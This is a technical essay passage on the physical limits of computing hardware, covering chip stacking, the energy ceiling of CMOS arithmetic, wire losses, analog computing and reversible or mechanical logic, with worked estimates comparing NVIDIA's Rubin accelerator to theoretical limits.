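A chip's transistors and wires occupy roughly the top 10 micrometres. Almost all the rest of the thickness is plain silicon that supports them and spreads their heat, so stacking thin layers of circuitry could in principle raise the density many times over.

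Memory makers already stack circuits in layers. Flash memory, which keeps its data without power, has more than 300 layers of cells in a single chip. The DRAM beside an AI accelerator comes in stacks of up to 16 thinned chips, joined by vertical wires through the silicon. In the newest standard, the whole stack is 0.775 mm thick, about the same as one ordinary chip. Memory stacks well because only a small fraction of the cells are active at any moment, so each layer gives off little heat.

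A layer of fast logic gives off tens of watts per square centimetre, and a second layer sends its heat through the same surface. Heat from the layer farthest from the cooler also has to cross every other layer and the poorly conducting material that bonds them. According to Nanowerk (2011), IBM researchers estimated that stacks of very thin processors could reach a power density of 5 kW per cubic centimetre. That is five times what Drexler's thesis allowed for water-cooled rod logic. IBM's test systems piped water between the layers, which removes the heat but uses some of the space that stacking saves.

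In practice, manufacturers stack one layer of dense logic with a layer that produces less heat. AMD sells processors with a layer of cache memory bonded to the cores. The cache originally sat on top, but in 2024 AMD moved it underneath so that the cores would be next to the cooler. Since 2023, AMD's accelerators have also had their arithmetic chips on top of base chips that hold cache and communication circuits.

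Heat is probably the main obstacle to taller logic stacks. Power for the upper layers also has to pass through the lower ones, and one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack. Each added layer costs about as much to process as a separate chip, so stacking saves space without making transistors cheaper.

Backside wiring makes more limited use of the third dimension. The manufacturer grinds away most of the silicon and runs the power lines underneath the transistors, which leaves the wiring on top free for signals. Intel, which put the method into production in 2025, says it increases usable area by 5 to 10%. But the thinner silicon spreads heat less well, so hot spots are harder to cool.

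### One accelerator at three scales

NVIDIA's Rubin performs 35 petaFLOPS in dense FP4 and reportedly draws 2.3 kW. It has two main chips, each about as large as lithography machines can print in one exposure (858 square millimetres). At 0.775 mm thick, they together contain 1.3 cubic centimetres of silicon weighing about 3 grams.

The package adds the memory stacks, a base that connects everything, and a lid. The table uses assumed values of 8 by 8 by 0.5 cm and 150 grams for the package. The assumed values for a rack of 72 accelerators are about 1.5 cubic metres and 1.5 tonnes, plus a fifth for its share of the pumps and heat exchangers. The package and rack dimensions could be off by about 50%.

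| Rubin, dense FP4 | Volume | Mass | Watts per cm³ | Operations a second per litre | Operations a second per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare silicon | 1.3 cm³ | 3.1 g | 1,700 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Package | 32 cm³ | 150 g | 72 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Rack with cooling | 1,800 litres | 1,800 kg | 0.13 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

Operations per litre fall almost 20,000-fold from the silicon to the rack, so a density figure means little without a stated scale. The bare silicon already has a higher heat density than Drexler's water-cooled cube, although its figure of 1,700 W per cubic centimetre is somewhat too high because it includes the memory's power. Rubin can sustain that heat density only because its silicon is so thin.

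Operations per unit volume also depend on the number format. Anderson's *Petascale Computing in a Cubic Meter by 2015* describes a goal at MIT Lincoln Laboratory of 10¹⁵ sustained 32-bit operations a second in one cubic metre, for use on ships and submarines. The Rubin rack's peak 32-bit rate is about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per cubic metre, only five times the goal for 2015. In FP4, it performs about 270 times as many operations a second in the same space as at that 32-bit rate.

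Drexler's water-cooled cube is most comparable with the package, since neither includes the pumps or the power supply. The cube would perform about 9,000 times as many instructions per litre as the package performs FP4 operations, and about 30,000 times as many per kilogram. If the same interlocks did FP4 arithmetic, at 300 to 3,000 interlock cycles per operation, the advantage per litre would rise to a factor of between 3 million and 30 million. The cube's higher heat density accounts for only a factor of 14, and energy per operation accounts for the rest. Any error in Drexler's friction estimate would therefore change operations per litre by almost the same factor.

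For a complete installation, even the factor of 14 might disappear. The 72 packages in a Rubin rack fill about 2.3 of its 1,800 litres, and most of the rest goes to power conversion, networking, pipes, pumps and air. A rod-logic machine drawing the same 227 kW would have a core of about a quarter of a litre, but it would also need space for power delivery and cooling. If that took as much room per watt as it does in current racks, the machine's advantage per litre would be no larger than its advantage per joule, which is probably five to six orders of magnitude if Drexler's energy figures are right.

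## How much further conventional electronics can go

How much further conventional electronics can improve depends mainly on energy efficiency, because operations per litre depend mostly on operations per joule. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS could eventually reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, which is 310 to 420 times what NVIDIA's Rubin does at its rated peak. That estimate assumes transistors and wires far smaller than any on the industry's roadmaps. Stricter assumptions about voltage and reliability cut the remaining gain to a little over a hundredfold. The transistors that manufacturers plan to build would give about a tenfold gain, and only if designers also remove most of the overhead from their circuits.

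### Two energies for each operation

The model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

E = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch, and N is the number of switches in one 4-bit operation. The model assumes that every switch also charges one wire, with average length L and capacitance c per unit of length. V is the supply voltage. Each input has a range, and the middle values below are geometric means (the square root of low times high) because the model treats every factor of ten within a range as equally likely. An attofarad (aF) is 10⁻¹⁸ farad.

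| Input | Low | High | Middle | Chips today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.03 aJ | 1 aJ | 0.17 aJ | 30–50 aJ |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 | 1,000–1,400 (inferred) |
| Wire capacitance per micrometre | 20 aF | 200 aF | 63 aF | 200 aF |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm | 240 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | 0.24 V | 0.7 V |

Ho and colleagues use a range of 7 kT to 240 kT for the energy per switch. They took it from earlier studies of the least energy an irreversible switch can use, and widened it somewhat. Even the top of the range is 30 to 50 times less than a current transistor uses. They took the switch count from their 4-bit multiplier, with and without overheads.

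Wire capacitance is the input that has improved least. Ho and colleagues found that it stayed at about 200 aF per micrometre in every industry roadmap from 2007 to 2022, and the 2022 edition forecast no change for another 15 years. A better insulator could reduce it at most about fourfold, because silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 4 and empty space has 1. Spreading the wires apart would reduce it further but make them longer. The tenfold reduction at the optimistic end therefore looks hard to justify.

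The wire lengths are based on a rough inference from the H100. If all its 700 W went into charging wires at 1 V, and a tenth of its transistors switched in each cycle, each switching transistor would charge about 240 nm of wire. That is five times the 48 nm gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring gates. Ho and colleagues assume that this ratio will hold as chips shrink. Their longest wire length assumes the 38 nm pitch that the 2022 roadmap forecast for 2037. Their shortest assumes a transistor 2.5 nm wide, with a gate as narrow as one repeating unit of the silicon crystal.

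### Reproducing the result by hand

With the middle values, switching takes 0.17 aJ × 300, or about 52 aJ. A wire 49 nm long has a capacitance of 3.1 aF, and charging it at 0.24 V takes 0.185 aJ, so 300 wires take about 55 aJ. The total is 107 aJ per operation, or 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

The published figure is half that. Ho and colleagues drew each input at random from its range many times, rather than using the middle values, and calculated the total each time. They also let wire capacitance, length and voltage be correlated, positively or negatively, to an unknown degree. In most draws, either the transistors or the wires use much more energy than the other, and the larger of the two makes up most of the total. This raises the typical total to about 210 aJ, which gives the geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵.

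The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so roughly two-thirds of the draws should fall between 9 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule. The spread reflects only the input ranges and is not evidence that those ranges are right.

The paper's range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, is wrong because it comes from multiplying by V where the formula has V². With V², the range is 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The error probably did not affect the headline result, since sampling with V instead of V² would give a mean about half the published one.

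### How low the voltage can go

Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so the voltage floor matters a great deal. Swanson and Meindl derived the theoretical minimum for a working CMOS gate:

V_min = 2(kT/e) × ln(1 + S / 60 mV)

Here e is the charge of an electron, and S is the change in gate voltage needed to change the current tenfold. At room temperature kT/e is about 26 mV. For an ideal transistor S is 60 mV and the minimum voltage is 36 mV. Below that minimum a gate can't restore a weakened signal, so a bit fades as it passes along a chain of gates.

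A swing of 36 mV is just enough for a gate to work, but it changes the current through an ideal transistor only about fourfold, so "off" is hardly different from "on". Ho and colleagues concluded that the necessary error correction would probably cancel the saving.

Leakage sets a higher floor. Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues (2004), in *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling*, simulated a signal passing along 50 inverters made in a 180 nm process. As they lowered the supply, the switching energy fell with the square of the voltage. But once the supply was below the transistors' threshold, the inverters slowed down exponentially, and every inverter in the chain went on leaking while the signal crawled through. Their energy model simplifies to:

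E ∝ V² × (1 + u × e^(−V / 39 mV))

The second term in the brackets is leakage. The number u is about 105 for this chain, and it increases with more gates or less frequent switching of each gate. Below about 180 mV, leakage uses more energy than switching. Total energy is lowest at 200 mV. At 100 mV, leakage uses eight times as much energy as switching, and the total is 40% higher than at 200 mV.

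Transistors that leak less would not change this minimum. Below the threshold, the switching current shrinks by the same factor as the leakage, so the gate takes longer to switch and leaks for longer. Ho and colleagues leave leakage out because modern transistors leak so little. That is reasonable at 0.6 V, but their range extends down to 0.1 V, where the formula suggests the true energy would be about nine times higher than the switching energy alone.

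The best voltage for a real processor would be above 200 mV. If only a tenth of the gates switch in each cycle, u rises to about 1,050 and the best voltage rises to about 0.32 V. Current transistors switch more sharply than those of 2004, which might bring it back to 0.25 V. The chip would also be very slow, so a given throughput would take much more silicon. Zhai and colleagues found that running below the threshold voltage is worthwhile only in special cases, such as devices that are nearly idle most of the time. Ho and colleagues cite another estimate that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 V, of which 0.2 V keeps leakage acceptable and 0.3 V delivers enough current. If 0.5 V is the floor, voltage can fall only by another factor of two.

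### How much energy a reliable switch needs

Random thermal motion sets a separate minimum energy. On the simplest estimate, the chance that heat carries a bit over a barrier of energy E is e^(−E/kT). At the bottom of the model's range, 7 kT, about one switch in 1,300 would fail. At the middle, 42 kT, a chip with as many transistors as the H100 would make around ten errors a second. At 60 kT, it would make one every few months.

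Mamaluy and colleagues use a floor of about 100 kT, or 0.4 aJ, for logic that has to give the same answer every time. This is more than twice the model's middle value. The floor is less cautious than it may look beside the figure for 60 kT, because a CMOS gate holds its bit as a voltage on a capacitor, and noise has to push that voltage only halfway to cause an error in the next gate. If CV² is 100 kT, the halfway point is five standard deviations away, and random noise would cross it about one time in 3.5 million. Many such glitches would die out before any circuit stored them, but several hundred kT might still be a safer floor for ordinary logic.

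The middle value is also extreme in the number of electrons it implies. A transistor that uses 0.17 aJ at 0.24 V moves four or five electrons, compared with about 280 in a current one, so a single electron trapped in the insulator would badly upset the switch.

Neural networks may not need such reliability. Mamaluy and colleagues note that workloads that tolerate random errors can operate below 100 kT. The saving seems modest, though, because going from 100 kT to 42 kT reduces the switching term only 2.4-fold and doesn't reduce the energy used by the wires unless the voltage drops too. A network can tolerate errors in the low bits of its numbers, but an error in an address or an instruction could ruin the calculation, so the control logic would still have to be reliable.

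### Recomputing the 207-fold gap

The H100 has no FP4 mode, so Ho and colleagues converted their ceiling to FP16 to compare the two. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as it does for a simple multiplier, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that assumption, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ in FP16, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². They gave even odds that progress would stop before that point. In their summary of the work, they give the range as 50 to 1,000 times.

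Current chips don't follow the square law. Rubin, AMD's MI455X and Microsoft's Maia 200 run FP4 only eight to nine times as fast as FP16, and Amazon's Trainium 3 runs it less than four times as fast. The energy ratio may be smaller still, because a chip may draw less than its rated power in FP16. Under the square law, an H100 with an FP4 mode would have reached 2.3 × 10¹³ operations per joule, which no 2026 chip reaches.

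Comparing FP4 with FP4 avoids the assumption altogether:

| Format | Ceiling, operations per joule | Gap to Rubin chip | Gap to Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, ceiling divided by 16 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 170 | 230 |
| FP16, ceiling divided by 8 | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ | 340 | 460 |
| FP4 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 310 | 420 |

The gap in FP4 is a factor of 310 to 420, larger than the published 207, even though the comparison uses chips launched four years after the H100. Most of the efficiency gained in those years came from shorter number formats, which the model had already included in its upper limit. The square law made the H100 look closer to that limit than it was. The correction raises the gap from 2.3 orders of magnitude to between 2.5 and 2.6, a small change compared with the model's own spread.

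### Which assumptions supply the gain

With today's values (transistors at 40 aJ, wires 240 nm long at 0.7 V and 300 switches per operation), the same formula gives about 19,000 aJ per operation. Rubin uses 66,000 to 90,000 aJ, which is equivalent to 1,000 to 1,400 switches, although some of that energy goes to memory and the clock. Eliminating this overhead would reduce the energy per operation by a factor of 3.5 to 4.7 without better transistors.

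The next table changes the other inputs and keeps 300 switches throughout, except in the sampled result.

| Case | Energy per FP4 operation | Operations per joule | Gain over Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's transistors and wires, lean circuits | 19,000 aJ | 5 × 10¹³ | 3.5–4.7 |
| Planned transistors (39 nm pitch) at 0.5 V | 6,800 aJ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 10–13 |
| 100 kT per switch, 0.2 V, today's wire capacitance | 580 aJ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 110–155 |
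| Sampled result of Ho and colleagues | 210 aJ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 310–420 |
| Middle value of every input | 107 aJ | 9.3 × 10¹⁵ | 610–840 |

The case with planned transistors assumes that capacitance shrinks in proportion to gate pitch, from 64 aF to 52 aF, and that wires are 190 nm long. The 100 kT case keeps those wires but needs transistors with a capacitance of about 10 aF, a sixth of the present value. Its wires use nearly four times as much energy as its transistors. Nobody has shown how to make billions of such transistors, but the case breaks no known limit and avoids the model's more doubtful choices on voltage and wire capacitance. About two orders of magnitude therefore seems a better central estimate for the ceiling than two and a half.

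### What the roadmaps expect

The model takes its roadmap figures from the 2022 edition of the IRDS. IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* page also lists a 2024 edition and a 2025 update. A newer forecast from imec, the Belgian research centre whose roadmap guides much of the industry, gives almost the same dimensions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, the gate pitch will shrink from about 48 nm now to 45 nm in 2028 and 42 nm around 2030, stay there until the mid-2030s, and reach 39 nm by 2038. The 2022 IRDS projected 38 nm by 2037.

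Density will improve more than that. Imec expects the height of a standard logic cell to fall from 132 nm to 50 nm, partly because manufacturers will start stacking CMOS's two transistor types on top of each other in about 2033. Height times pitch would then fall to a little under a third of its current value. Shorter cells need shorter wires, which saves some energy, but stacking also generates more heat per square millimetre.

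Imec's dimensions don't translate directly into energy, but past and forecast savings per generation give a range. Over the five generations between now and 2038, energy per switch would fall by a factor of 1.8 at the 11% saving per generation in the 2020 IRDS forecast, or by a factor of 6 at the 30% that TSMC achieved with its 2 nm process. The planned transistors in the table fall within this range, using a third as much energy as today's. The roadmaps to 2038 therefore cover between about an eighth and two-fifths of the distance to the 100 kT floor, measured in orders of magnitude.

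Mamaluy and colleagues cite a more ambitious US Department of Energy roadmap, which targets a 100-fold gain in the energy efficiency of microelectronics within ten years and a 1,000-fold gain within twenty. If the baseline were a chip like Rubin at its peak, the 1,000-fold gain would exceed even the middle-value case. Whole systems waste far more energy than chips at their peak, so part of the gain could come from memory, cooling and better use of the hardware.

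Epoch AI, the research group where Ho worked on the energy model, had earlier approached the question through transistor size. Its *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to the speeds of 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all the progress. It then assumed that transistors would stop shrinking between 0.7 and 3 nm, and that each core needs a minimum number of transistors. It forecast that speed would plateau between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations a second, not counting matrix units.

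Rubin's rated 1.3 × 10¹⁴ is already inside that range. Taken literally, the forecast leaves less than a factor of eight for 32-bit speed per chip. This limit is not directly comparable with the energy ceiling, because the forecast counts operations per second and does not explicitly model heat. Its measure of size is also weak, because Epoch AI used the names of manufacturing processes as a stand-in for transistor dimensions, which they no longer match. On imec's roadmap, the "0.7 nm" generation arrives in 2033 with gates still 42 nm apart. The names will have reached the supposed atomic limit while the transistors remain much larger than atoms. Economics or heat may still cause a plateau, but atomic size won't cause one on that date.

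### The dispute over wires

Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay comparing brains with chips, that wires leave much less room for improvement. Cannell modelled a wire as a row of tiles, each about 1 nm long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron. Passing a bit from one tile to the next would dissipate at least 0.1 electronvolts for an unreliable signal and 1 electronvolt for a reliable one. This comes to 10 to 100 aJ per micrometre, and wires on real chips use about 100 aJ per micrometre. Cannell concluded that graphics processors were one to two orders of magnitude from their practical limits, and probably closer to one.

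In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes rejects the model of a wire as a row of tiles that each hold a bit. He considers a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises over 0.1 nanoseconds. The signal travels so fast that the voltage rises almost evenly along the whole wire. The tiles never hold different bits, so none of them erases anything, and the Landauer limit doesn't apply to them.

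Byrnes traces the loss to a mismatch of voltages. A signal of about 0.7 mV would be easily distinguishable from the noise on a wire, but a transistor needs about 500 mV to switch reliably. Chips run their wires at the transistor's voltage, and because energy grows with the square of the voltage, the wires use nearly a million times more energy than necessary. Removing that excess would take either a tiny voltage converter at every gate or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes lists several candidates, including piezoelectric converters and miniature relays, and thinks at least some face no fundamental obstacle, but doesn't expect any of them in commercial chips soon.

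Byrnes took up the argument after a contest offered small cash prizes for checking Cannell's essay. One entry used the published specifications of a 100-metre coaxial cable to calculate a loss of about 0.05 aJ per bit per micrometre, 1/200 of Cannell's lower figure. A law of physics would have to cover both a thick cable and a wire on a chip, despite their differences. The organiser, a self-described layman, wrote in the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the tile model "seems likely invalid". The four winners included Byrnes and Ege Erdil, a co-author of the CMOS model.

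Byrnes has the stronger argument on the physics, but Cannell's numbers may still be a fair guide for ordinary transistors. At 0.2 V and today's capacitance, a wire uses 8 aJ per micrometre, almost exactly Cannell's lower figure. The middle values from Ho and colleagues give about 4 aJ per micrometre.

The wires in the model are only 49 nm long, which limits the effect of a high energy per micrometre. Using 10 aJ per micrometre in the middle-value calculation lowers the ceiling from 9.3 × 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10¹⁵, less than a factor of two. Using 100 aJ lowers it to 6.6 × 10¹⁴, which is still 40 to 60 times better than Rubin. Cannell's pessimism is based as much on the long paths between processor and memory, which the model omits because it counts only the wires within the arithmetic unit.

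### Memory, and machines the model leaves out

The ceiling would be lower if it included memory. Reading a 4-bit number from DRAM takes as much energy as 94,000 operations at the ceiling. As with rod logic, even perfectly efficient arithmetic would make a chip only about three times as efficient as Rubin if it kept the same memory and reused its data no better. To get near the ceiling, an accelerator would also need about a hundredfold improvement in memory, through more efficient reads or more data reuse.

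As arithmetic becomes more efficient, moving data across the chip also takes more energy relative to computing, so designers have a greater need to keep each number close to where the chip will use it. With the model's middle values for capacitance and voltage, sending a 4-bit number along 6 mm of wire would take about 90,000 aJ, as much energy as more than 400 operations at the ceiling. On Rubin, the same transfer takes as much energy as about 30 operations.

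In-memory computing is the extreme case of this, doing the arithmetic inside the memory array. Ho and colleagues exclude it because their definition of CMOS keeps memory and logic separate. Including it would not by itself raise their efficiency figure, because their model already counts no energy for reading memory, but it could help a real machine approach that figure. The difficulty is capacity, since an array that holds a large neural network has to store hundreds of gigabytes.

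Analog computing could go beyond the model. A digital multiplier represents each bit with its own voltages and needs hundreds of switches, while an analog circuit can represent an entire number as an amount of charge. Mamaluy and colleagues describe a scheme called 2T1C (two transistors, one capacitor) that replaces the thousands of switching events in a digital multiplication and addition with a few charge transfers. They expect it to meet a target of 1,000 to 100,000 aJ per operation, counting the device alone. They think better digital switches alone can't reach that target.

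This seems to conflict with a digital ceiling of 210 aJ, but the two estimates assume different transistors. Mamaluy and colleagues assume a switch uses 30 to 50 aJ, so even the most efficient 8-bit operation, which takes thousands of switches, uses about 100,000 aJ. Ho and colleagues allow the switch itself to improve about 200-fold. Rubin's peak FP4 rate already falls inside the target band, but the band is for wall-plug energy, which includes memory, idle time and cooling. Analog circuits would therefore be most valuable if digital transistors stop improving while still well above their minimum energy.

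The accuracy required limits how far analog can go. Charge comes in whole electrons, and random variation in their number makes the result less accurate. Cannell estimates that 8-bit accuracy takes about 100,000 electrons at 0.1 electronvolts each, or 1,600 aJ. The digital ceiling for 8-bit numbers would be about 850 aJ under the square law, so analog has no advantage there. But each bit of accuracy removed cuts the number of electrons fourfold. Accuracy of 4 bits would take about 400 electrons and 6 aJ, roughly one-thirtieth of the digital ceiling for 4-bit numbers. A working chip would lose much of that gain when it converted its results back to digital form, because a sum over thousands of products needs more than 4 bits of accuracy. Mamaluy and colleagues add that the transistors would need redesigning for a steady, proportional response, with tight limits on leakage and on variation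 between devices.

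## Gains that would need reversible or mechanical logic

The ceiling for conventional electronics is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per joule, because every CMOS switch turns its signal energy into heat. In theory, logic that recovered this energy could exceed the ceiling by about four orders of magnitude if it still erased a few bits in each operation, and by more if it erased almost none. Measured savings are far smaller. An energy-recovering chip that Vaire Computing tested in 2025 cut an adder's energy use by about 30%.

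### From erased bits to operations per joule

At the Landauer limit of 2.9 zJ per bit, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought reasons that an 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one and so erases 8 bits, which it rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10¹³ that Forethought assumes for current chips.

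Ten erasures is a very low count. An 8-bit version of the multiplier in Ho and colleagues' model would have 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders, with 176 output bits in total. In an ordinary circuit, each output loses its old value when the next pair of numbers arrives, so one multiplication can erase up to 176 bits. Adding the product to a running total erases more. To erase only 10 bits, the multiplier would have to undo its intermediate results without erasing them, so it would already be mostly reversible. For ordinary logic, 100 to 1,000 erasures seems a better assumption.

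Reliability can also raise the energy needed for each erasure. If the machine dissipates the energy of a bit's protective barrier whenever the bit changes, as CMOS does, each erasure takes roughly 100 kT instead of 0.69 kT.

| Bits erased per 8-bit operation | Operations per joule at the Landauer limit | Operations per joule at 100 kT per bit | Orders of magnitude above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 6.5 or 4.4 |
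| 100 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 5.5 or 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 or 2.4 |

The lowest figure, 2.4 × 10¹⁵, is only twice the CMOS ceiling, as expected, because 1,000 erasures at 100 kT each comes close to describing an efficient CMOS chip. However, no law of physics requires dissipating the reliability margin. Drexler's register lowers its barrier before it erases a bit, so the barrier can be as high as the designer chooses and a slow erasure still dissipates little more than kT ln 2.

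### How reversible logic gets round the limit

The Fredkin gate, a standard reversible gate, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first bit through unchanged and swaps the other two if the first is 1. Passing the outputs through the same gate again recovers the inputs.

Designers can build any logic circuit from Fredkin gates, but the gates also produce unwanted output bits, and resetting those bits would reintroduce the Landauer energy loss. The machine therefore copies out its answer and runs the calculation backwards, as in the retractile cascade that Freitas describes. This roughly doubles the number of steps and requires extra lines to hold the intermediate bits. The design tool *RENESIS*, which converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones, compares this overhead with the energy saved for each circuit.

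Keeping the information only removes the theoretical minimum. To save energy in practice, the machine also has to move its signals gently. In ordinary CMOS, nearly the full supply voltage appears across a transistor when it starts to charge the next gate. Adiabatic logic uses a supply that ramps up and down instead, so the voltage across the transistor stays small throughout. If a charge CV flows over a time t, the current is CV/t, and a resistance R turns this much energy into heat:

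E = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

The formula holds when t is much longer than RC, the circuit's natural response time. Doubling the ramp time halves the loss. The energy lost to friction in a slow mechanical part follows the same rule, with drag in place of resistance.

### What the slower speed costs

Ordinary CMOS would use 490 aJ per cycle to switch a logic node with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, a supply of 0.7 V and a resistance of 10,000 ohms. The node's response time, RC, is 10 picoseconds, so ramping the voltage over 1 nanosecond loses a hundredth of the 490 aJ in each direction. The total loss is about 10 aJ per cycle, 50 times less than in ordinary CMOS.

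A full cycle needs a rise, a pause, a fall and another pause, which together take 4 nanoseconds. The circuit therefore runs at 250 MHz, about a tenth of a current accelerator's clock speed, so matching the accelerator's throughput takes ten times as many circuits. Slowing the ramps another tenfold would bring the ideal saving to 500-fold, but would take 100 times as many circuits.

For today's data centres, buying ten accelerators to save most of the electricity that one uses would cost far more than it saved. An accelerator that draws 2.3 kW for five years uses about 100 megawatt-hours, which costs around $8,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while accelerators of that class sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Reversible logic therefore needs hardware that is much cheaper per gate.

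Slow operation makes more sense where heat limits how much hardware fits into a space. Each slow circuit in the example gives off only 1/500 of the heat of the fast one, because it uses 1/50 of the energy per cycle and runs 1/10 as many cycles per second. A designer could stack many layers of such circuits under the same cooler.

Transistor leakage limits how far this can go. If each node leaks a billionth of an ampere, a tenth of the typical figure that Ho and colleagues cite for a transistor, leakage dissipates 2.8 aJ over a 4-nanosecond cycle and 28 aJ over a 40-nanosecond one. The total loss is lowest at a cycle of about 7.5 nanoseconds, where the saving is 47-fold.

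*Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) identifies further losses by simulating adiabatic gates in a TSMC manufacturing process. The test circuits included a 2 × 2 multiplier and a 4-bit comparator. One loss occurs because transistors have a threshold voltage. As the supply ramps down, a transistor turns off before all the charge has left the node, and the remaining charge is wasted however slow the ramp. If 0.3 V remained on the node above, it would waste 45 aJ, more than four times the resistive loss, and cut the saving from 47-fold to about 9-fold. The simulations also showed unnecessary charging of the output node and losses that depend on the gate's complexity.

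*RENESIS* notes that when an adiabatic gate erases information, it dissipates energy comparable to that of ordinary switching, far above the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. In the example, dumping a full charge would waste 245 aJ, some 85,000 times that limit. Adiabatic CMOS would therefore have to avoid nearly all erasure to keep its advantage over ordinary CMOS.

### Test chips and the power supply

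The power supply that recovers the energy is an even bigger obstacle. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything large enough to sell. DeBenedictis calls this an "infinite loop", in which funders keep paying new teams to reach the same milestone.

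About as much power flows into a reversible chip's circuits as into those of the CMOS chip it replaces, but the reversible chip returns most of that energy to the supply. The supply usually stores the returned energy in an inductor, a coil that exchanges energy with the chip's capacitance every cycle. A reversible chip that replaces a 100 W CMOS chip running at 1 GHz has to pass about 0.1 microjoules back and forth every nanosecond.

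Engineers rate an inductor by its quality factor Q. A resonant circuit loses roughly 2π/Q of its stored energy per cycle when Q is high. Keeping the 50-fold saving in the example would require a Q above 300. A coil on a silicon chip typically manages 10 to 20, and at a Q of 10 the circuit loses nearly half its stored energy every cycle. DeBenedictis argues that this loss, which researchers had identified by 1993, is the main reason the technology never scaled up.

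As a remedy, DeBenedictis proposes superconducting "kinetic" inductors, which store energy in the motion of the charge carriers instead of in a magnetic field. These inductors can be packed much closer together, but they have to be cold. One layer of them could supply Intel's Horse Ridge, a chip that controls quantum computers at 4 kelvin and dissipates at most 165 milliwatts. An AI accelerator such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers. The paper is a planning study, and its case is strongest for circuits that already have to run cold.

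Vaire, a London start-up, has tried the conventional approach with everything on one chip. Its Ice River test chip includes the energy-recycling supply, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the team had put more effort into the resonator, the circuit that recycles the energy, and kept the logic simple, with just shift registers and adders.

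Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that Vaire's 22 nm chip, running at 500 MHz, had an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, where 1 would mean no net gain. If the factor is the energy an ordinary circuit would use divided by the energy the chip used, the savings are 44% and 29%. The adder's 29% is consistent with the "around 30 percent" in TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*. In May 2025, Vaire had said that initial tests showed it could halve the electricity used for many computations (Kahn, 2025, in Fortune).

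The capacitor array does no computing, so its losses come mainly from the resonator. It still used 56% as much energy as an ordinary circuit would, while the adder used 71%. The comparison is rough because the loads differ, but it suggests the resonator wastes more energy than the logic, which supports DeBenedictis's diagnosis.

Ice River is good evidence that logic and an energy-recycling supply can work together on an ordinary chip and save energy overall. But its 29% saving is only about what TSMC achieved by moving from its 3 nm generation to 2 nm, and it came from an adder without the memory or control circuits of a processor. Earley said the second chip would focus on the logic and aim for competitive power, performance and area.

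### A computer made of links and joints

A mechanical part has no leakage current and no threshold voltage, so it can in principle run slowly without the penalties that limit adiabatic CMOS. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes a design meant to exploit this. The design uses only stiff bars, called links, and joints that let them turn, with no sliding rods.

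The basic mechanism is a parallelogram of links that can stand upright for 0 or lean for 1. Two parallelograms joined by a connecting link make a "lock". Either can lean, but once one has, the angle of the connecting link keeps the other from moving.

The other building block is the "balance", a bar with a joint in the middle and one at each end, like a pair of scales, with each end connected to a lock. The input data lock one end in place, and when the clock pushes the middle of the bar, the free end moves and carries the result to the next stage. Locks and balances are enough to build NAND gates, Fredkin gates and memory. If the clock runs backwards, the data move backwards through the machine.

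In the molecular version, each joint turns on single chemical bonds between carbon atoms. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*, estimated the friction by simulating a small diamond rotor held in a diamond housing by a bond at each end, 10,345 atoms in all. The drag hardly slowed the rotor during each 5-nanosecond simulation, so they calculated the drag from random fluctuations in the rotor's spin, which come from the same atomic collisions.

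They got a drag coefficient k of 2.4 × 10⁻³⁵ kg m²/s, with an uncertainty of about 40%. For nested carbon nanotubes, the same method gave a value 120 times higher that agreed with earlier simulations. The energy a joint loses when it turns through an angle φ in time t is:

E = kφ²/t

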